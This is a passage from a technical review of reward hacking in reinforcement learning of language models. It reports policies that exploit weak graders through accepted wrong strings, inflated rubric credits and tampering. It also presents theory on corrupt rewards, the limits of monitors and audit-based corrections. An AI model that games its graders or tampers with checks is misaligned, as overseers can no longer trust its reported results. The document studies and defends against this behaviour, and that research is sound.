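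Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find these exploits, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that stronger policies may gain less from them. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy had 96, 164 and 191 accepted errors, compared with an average of 655 for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A string that passes on 30% of questions would raise the average reward of a policy that solves 15% of them but lower that of a policy that solves 60%, as with the false arm of the two-armed bandit.

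### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, a language model can grade responses against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader judges the response to meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Each run lasted five passes through the data and used one seed.

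Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited on 300 test questions. A credit counted as wrong if all three models rejected it.

| Grader | Questions | Verdicts on untrained model's responses that were false positives | New credits that were wrong during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
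| GPT-4o-mini | science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns are not directly comparable because one covers all verdicts and the other covers only new credits. Criteria that change from failed to met are also likely to include many borderline cases. The growth during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the gap between the columns. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same growth under the weak grader.

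The true quality of the responses suffered too. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

Unlike the collapsed policies, which settled on a single trick, these policies received wrong credit in three ways, in similar proportions: the grader credited criteria that the response only partly met, claims that the response never stated, and content that was related to the criterion but did not satisfy it. These proportions barely changed during training or between graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The policies therefore seem to have learned to write more of the kinds of responses that the grader already misjudged.

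### Would better graders solve this?

The runs with xVerify and GPT-OSS-120B support the view that a better grader is enough, as do Li and colleagues' results with a hardened Qwen3-30B. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong responses that included strings from their search. On a separate set of strings, the share of questions for which the grader accepted at least one string fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, while it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. None of 20 training runs with the hardened grader collapsed. On MATH, the average number of accepted errors per run fell from 655 to 42, but about 12% of rewarded responses were still wrong.

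Li and colleagues then repeated the search on two other models with a new random seed and found 3,954 new strings. The hardened grader accepted at least one of them on an average of 10.25% of questions, and on 19% of GSM8K questions. Part of this rise may come from the larger number of strings, which gives more chances for one to work. A search of the hardened grader's own likely outputs found no string that worked. No policy in the 20 runs exploited the remaining weaknesses enough to cause a collapse, but the runs were short and used a very small model.

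Zhao and colleagues hardened a 7-billion-parameter grader by adding 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, labelled as wrong, to its training data. It then accepted only 0.1% of their empty responses. Li and colleagues later searched for strings that this grader wrongly accepted, and found at least one for 9.6% of MATH questions.

Hardening a grader can also make it easier to fool. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on ten strings of varied kinds, the share of questions on which it accepted at least one held-out string fell from 30% to 4%. When they used 50 strings, most of them of just two kinds, the share rose to 99.9%. They tried each recipe only once, so chance may have played a part.

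Simpler changes give mixed results. Zhao and colleagues let graders reason before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better on maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and graders often need to see such questions to judge the answer.

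More accurate grading has so far brought small gains in training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding a language model to the matcher raised the best average score from 55.0 to 57.3 on DeepScaleR and from 58.7 to 60.6 on another maths set. On science questions, where the matcher rejected about half of the correct answers, the score rose from 41.4% to 45.0%. These gains probably come from fewer false negatives, since the matcher produced few false positives. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly finds that a strong language-model grader matters most when answers are hard to verify.

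Better grading also can't correct a rubric that omits something important. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

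Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which give 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and 8.6% to checking facts and avoiding faults. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, even if the grader applies every criterion correctly. The three judges are language models and may share some biases, but they all agreed on the direction of the changes.

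## What verdicts alone cannot reveal, and what audits add

Better tests, sounder proof checking and stronger graders all reduce the number of wrong answers that verifiers accept, but some usually remain. A learner could still keep its guarantee if it knew which rewards were wrong, but it can't work that out from the verdicts alone. In the two-armed bandit, for example, a faulty verifier and a perfect one gave the same verdicts. To tell them apart, a learner needs some information or assumption about correctness that the verdicts don't supply.

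### The corrupt reward problem

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the Markov decision process to separate the true reward from the observed reward. Its corrupt reward Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, plus a true reward function that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function then converts the true reward in each state into the reward that the learner observes.

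To describe a verifier this way, let a state be a prompt with a complete response. The true reward is c and the observed reward is V. The corruption function changes 0 to 1 for a false positive and 1 to 0 for a false negative, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

In one of their examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. In another, an imaginary household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

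The learner is given the set of possible worlds, but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret, measured in true reward, that it would have in any of these worlds.

### Opposite worlds with the same observations

Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and the proof works by swapping good and bad:

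1. Take any world and construct its opposite, in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value. Choose the opposite world's corruption function so that every state still shows the same observed reward.
2. A policy sees the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. The two true rewards at each step add up to 1. If the policy earns G over t steps in the first world, it therefore earns t − G in the opposite one.
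4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the first world. The most that any policy can earn in the opposite world is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the opposite one, and the two add up to M − m.
5. At least one of these regrets is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, picking the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

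Suppose a learner can stay in either of two states, one with an observed reward of 1 and the other with an observed reward of 0. If it spends 90% of its time in the first state, its regret per step is 0.1 when the observed rewards are correct and 0.9 when they are reversed. The learner gets the lowest worst-case regret, 0.5 per step, by ignoring the rewards and splitting its time equally.

Everitt and colleagues say this isn't surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true reward. But the earlier pair of bandits shows that much less doubt can cause serious harm, since only arm 2 was in question there.

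### A learner that doubts its rewards

Everitt and colleagues test whether a learner can do better by assuming that few states are corrupt and treating its rewards only as evidence. Their Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward. They also make the environment easy by letting the learner reach every state and stay in any of them, and by including many states with high rewards.

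Even so, if as few as two of n risky states can be corrupt, this learner's worst-case regret over some class of worlds approaches 1 − 1/n per step. A learner that maximises the observed reward does equally badly.

In an environment with 100 states whose observed rewards run from 0.01 to 1.00, a Bayesian learner that assigns corruption a low prior probability visits them all and then settles in the state that shows 1.00. But that state's true reward could be 0.01 and the true reward of the state that shows 0.01 could be 1.00, with the other 98 observed rewards accurate. In that case, the learner gets 0.99 less per step than it would in the best state, and it never observes anything that would lead it to leave.

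The proof requires that, in some world, the learner's starting probabilities leave it with a single favourite state. Nearly all choices of probabilities meet this condition. But the theorem concerns the worst case. No policy earns more true reward than the Bayesian learner's on average, when the possible worlds are weighted by the learner's starting probabilities. So a Bayesian learner can do well if those probabilities are sensible, but they must come from something other than the rewards.

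### The same argument for language models

Moya and colleagues apply a similar argument to RLVR. They assume that a monitor has the whole training record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness. If the verifier has no false negatives, every rejected response is wrong, but the record is compatible with any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong. This limits what the monitor can learn in three ways.

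**Detection (Proposition 4.1).** Two training runs start from the same model with the same random choices. They differ only in the labelling, under which every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. At every step, both runs draw the same prompt and response, receive the same verdict and make the same update. Their records are identical, so a monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

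**Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Suppose we know that some accepted responses are wrong. Take a labelling that fits this knowledge and swap the "correct" and "wrong" labels on all accepted responses. The new labelling also contains accepted errors and produces the same record. Any prediction a monitor makes about an accepted response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the monitor errs with probability at least one half under at least one of them.

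**Control (Proposition 4.3).** A method might reduce accepted errors without identifying them. Moya and colleagues ask for *selective control*, in which φ falls and the success rate S does not. Swapping the labels exchanges φ and S, so selective control under both labellings would require the same quantity to fall and not to fall. Therefore, no correction computed from the record alone can guarantee selective control.

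The control result covers any penalty that depends only on the policy, a reference model and the verdicts, including the KL penalty.

Moya and colleagues illustrate this in their small bandit by penalizing the size of the reward gradient. They scored each run under two opposite labellings. With no penalty, every recorded update was selective under the first labelling and none was under the second. With the strongest penalty they tried, none was selective under the first and just under 25% were under the second. No recorded update was selective under both, so tuning the penalty only changed which labelling the updates were selective under.

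### What outside knowledge can rule out

These results are about guarantees that hold for every compatible labelling, including absurd ones, such as a labelling that counts an empty output as correct and a careful solution as wrong. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can rule out such labellings, and that a monitor may then succeed.

Researchers have used this kind of knowledge to catch many of the accepted errors described so far. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their policy's responses had become very short, which would seem suspicious to anyone who knows what a solution looks like. Helff and colleagues knew that a real rule about trains doesn't depend on the trains' names. In both cases, the training record contained the responses but not the standard for judging them.

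The impossibility results still hold without the assumption of no false negatives, because allowing them adds possible labellings and removes none. But false negatives complicate attempts to improve correctness, because the success rate can fall even while φ falls, if correct responses that the verifier rejects become rarer fast enough.

### Choosing at random among high rewards

Quantilisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, needs no additional feedback. A quantilising learner visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. It gives up some observed reward to avoid heading straight for the state whose reward is most inflated.

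Suppose the list contains m states and at most k states are corrupt. In the worst case, all k are on the list and worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly δ. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step,

regret per step ≤ 1 − δ · (1 − k/m)

A higher threshold raises δ but shortens the list. If there are n states and at least a share 1 − δ of them show a reward of δ or more, the best threshold is 1 − √(k/n), and the bound becomes

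regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

The loss per step is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are and 0.53 if 10% are. It does not shrink with more training, so the total loss still grows linearly. But the loss per step is far lower than the regret of nearly 1 that the Bayesian learner can incur in an equally easy environment.

The method depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tried it on a grid of 25 tiles, where one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilising learner earned an average true reward of 0.77 at the threshold the formula recommends, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, a standard algorithm. With only one goal tile, it earned 0.05, which a lower threshold raised to 0.38. Results varied a lot between runs because a learner that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

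Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one to a good state, a learner that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilising learner chooses between states rather than actions, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

In most tasks, a learner can't collect reward by staying in one state, so the general version of the method samples from policies that earn their rewards in different states. Its bound has the same form. Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use, because it has to evaluate every fixed policy first, and the bound is weak if the learner spends much of its time travelling between rewards.

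With a binary verifier, every accepted response has the same reward, so there is no threshold to tune. A natural approach is to choose at random among accepted responses from the starting model, rather than uniformly among all accepted strings, many of which may be nonsense. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 − q, the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues measured. This method would stop training from amplifying an accepted error, but it wouldn't remove errors that the model already makes.

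### Learning from rejections only

If a verifier has no false negatives, its rejections are always right, but its acceptances may be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose training on the rejections alone. This suits checks that can find a fault but can't certify success, such as incomplete tests or the constraints of a logic puzzle.

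They measured how one-sided several checks are on responses from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Questions | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong (q) | Wrong answers that the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | format and domain constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% |
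| OlympiadBench | the model judging its own answers | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Rejections by the tests and constraints were always right, and 95.8% of rejections were right when the model judged itself. The TACO row shows again how much q depends on difficulty. The tests catch 88% of wrong programs, but these figures imply that only about 6% of the model's programs are correct, so most programs that pass are wrong.

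The method, NOPO, lowers the probability of each rejected response relative to the starting model. This downward pressure weakens as the response becomes less likely. At a typical setting (β = 1), a response at a tenth of its original probability receives 18% of the initial pressure. NOPO also multiplies the update by the share of the group that passed. If four of 16 responses pass, the weight is 0.25, and if none pass, it is zero. Without this weight, when every attempt at a hard problem failed, the method would make all of them less likely without indicating which responses should become more likely.

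Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO by the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is correct. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Questions | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| CodeContests | 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
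| LiveCodeBench | 16 | 34.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 512 | 42.3% | 41.7% | 50.9% |

NOPO gives up most of GRPO's improvement on a single attempt but produces a wider range of solutions. Across five sets of questions and two models, it had the best score with 16 attempts in nine of ten cases. The exception was OlympiadBench with the larger model, whose self-checks caught only 9% of wrong answers. Training on CodeContests with NOPO also raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts on three other programming sets from 23.7% to 29.5%, while GRPO left it at 23.3%.

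A user benefits from 512 varied attempts only if something can pick out the correct one. If the only way to choose is the same incomplete set of tests, wrong programs will also pass. These scores also don't show whether wrong programs that pass the tests became rarer.

Theory gives a reason to doubt that they would. Lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of others, including accepted errors. In the earlier softmax example, the direction that lowers the rejected answer's probability fastest is also the direction that raises the probability of acceptance fastest. An exact version of NOPO would therefore follow the same path as ordinary training, only more slowly, and the accepted error would still displace the correct answer.

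GRPO and NOPO differ when they train on samples, because GRPO directly strengthens the accepted responses it has drawn and NOPO doesn't. This probably explains why NOPO keeps more variety. But NOPO still uses only verdicts, so Proposition 4.3 applies to it as well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rejections indicate which responses a policy should avoid, but not where the probability should move.

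### Feedback from outside the state

Everitt and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because a learner in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward is too high, the learner gets no other evidence to correct it.

In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, a learner in one state can receive information about the reward of another state. While in the kitchen, the household robot could ask somebody whether standing in the shower is useful. Corruption then depends on the state where the learner receives the information, so a faulty sensor in the shower doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen.

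Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In each state, the learner gets readings of both rewards, 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These readings must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary learner sees only the current state's reward, so it reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only the possibility that both readings are wrong, which leaves three possible pairs of true rewards.

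Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner can discover every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k others, where k is the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote among the observations is always right. A Bayesian learner that maximises expected true reward then has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step goes to zero, which is the kind of guarantee that corrupt rewards had removed.

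For language models, the closest equivalent of a majority vote is to have several verifiers judge each response. The theorem then requires a limit on how many of them can be wrong about the same response, and similar graders, or tests written by one person, may well exceed that limit. An audit corresponds to the other condition, a trusted source that can judge any response.

### Restoring the bandit's guarantee with audits

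A small version of the two-armed bandit illustrates the value of a trusted source. The 10,000 rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of ten. UCB1 chooses one arm for each block, and the trusted source audits one answer per block. UCB1 receives only the audit results, which average 0.6 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2.

The rewards are now exact, so the theorem of Auer and colleagues applies to true regret. UCB1 chooses arm 2 for at most 158 of the 1,000 blocks, which limits true regret to about 947. True regret was at least 5,721 with verdicts alone, and would be at most 125 with a perfect verifier in every round. Checking a tenth of the answers therefore restores logarithmic growth, though with a larger constant. The audits have to continue because UCB1 keeps updating its estimates.

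A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to estimate each one's correctness separately, so what it learns from audits has to carry over to responses nobody checked.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to each training step. The obvious correction, which moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the probability of audited errors fastest, can also make correct responses less likely, because correct responses and accepted errors share parameters.

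Their solution is to remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate A and h the gradient of φ. The projected correction is

u = −λ · (h minus its component along g)

where λ sets its strength. Since u is perpendicular to g, it doesn't change how fast A is rising at that moment. Without false negatives A = S + φ, so whatever u takes from φ it adds to S.

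Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.4). The gradient of S is g − h, or (0.5, −0.4). The table shows how fast each quantity changes when λ = 6.

| Training step | A | φ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| With the unprojected correction | −2.00 | −1.96 | −0.04 |
| With the projected correction | +1.00 | −0.46 | +1.46 |

The unprojected correction reduces accepted errors but also slightly reduces correct responses. The projected correction does not change the growth of acceptance and shifts probability from accepted errors to correct responses.

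Theorem 5.1 states when this works. If λ times the squared length of the projected h exceeds h · g, then φ falls and S rises. In the example, this requires λ to be above about 3.1. The theorem also bounds the wrong share after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on the pressure that verdict-based training puts on the log odds of an accepted error, and κ measures how effective the correction remains as the policy changes. With q(0) = 30%, λκ = 2 and D = 0.4, the bound falls to 8.4% at t = 1 and then approaches 5%. The bound stays above zero if training keeps pushing towards errors.

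The guarantee assumes exact gradients, accurate audits that cover every error the policy produces and the verifier accepts, and a correction that stays effective throughout. A partial audit is also enough if the correction based on the errors it finds has roughly the same direction as one based on all the errors.

A developer can estimate h by auditing each accepted response with a known probability and weighting each error found by one over that probability. If a quarter of accepted responses are audited, each error counts four times. The estimate is right on average, but with few audits the large weights make it noisy, and an individual correction may point the wrong way.

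In the experiment with copied hints, GRPO alone left only 2.2% of responses correct. With the projected correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. Each run had only 320 responses, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones took at most about 80 audits per run on average.

That is very few, but the task was favourable because nearly all accepted errors came from a single habit, so finding one helped to suppress the rest. Zhang's accepted programs had many unrelated mistakes, so auditing one would probably reveal little about another. In Moya and colleagues' neural-network bandit, the audits covered a fixed set of responses, and φ was still high at the end of training when that set was small.

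Other remedies also bring in outside knowledge of correctness. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Repairing tests or hardening a grader builds that knowledge into the verifier.

### How many audits, and when

Suppose a developer audits 3,000 accepted answers drawn at random from a policy and finds no errors. If the share q of accepted answers that are wrong were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.1%. In general, n audits without an error give an upper limit on q of about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 audits and 0.01% for 30,000. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

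The result applies only to the policy that produced the answers. Once training has made some responses 1,000 times as likely, the ratio bound raises a limit of 0.1% to 100%, which rules nothing out.

Audits must be repeated as the policy changes, and they may have to be frequent. Wu and Tang's models began tampering at about step 25 and did not stop, so an audit every 100 steps could find no errors the first time and almost only errors the second.

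Spreading the same audit budget over training weakens the bound on q at each checkpoint. If the developer audits 300 answers at each of ten checkpoints and finds no errors, the combined 3,000 audits show that the *average* q over the checkpoints is below 0.1%. But q could still be 1% at the last checkpoint and zero before it. With 95% confidence for all ten checkpoints together, the developer can conclude only that q is below about 1.8% at each.

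A developer can also audit continuously, checking each accepted response with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, the policy will on average have produced 100 accepted errors by the time an audit catches one, regardless of how often errors occur. In the hint-copying experiment, audits at this rate would have caught about one to three errors in the entire run. If the developer audits a quarter of accepted responses instead, the policy will on average have produced four accepted errors by the time an audit catches one.

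An audit's results also depend on which prompts the answers come from. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, 91% of accepted answers to the hard prompt were wrong, but a random sample of 3,000 accepted answers would include only about seven from that prompt. Auditing the same number of answers from each prompt, as Zhang's audit did, would expose the problem almost at once.

All these figures assume that the auditor is always right, but auditors do make mistakes, as Zhang found with the stricter tests. If the auditor misses half of all errors at random, the limit doubles, so 3,000 clean audits show only that q is below 0.2%. If the auditor always misses one type of error, no number of audits will reveal it, and a correction based on them won't suppress it.
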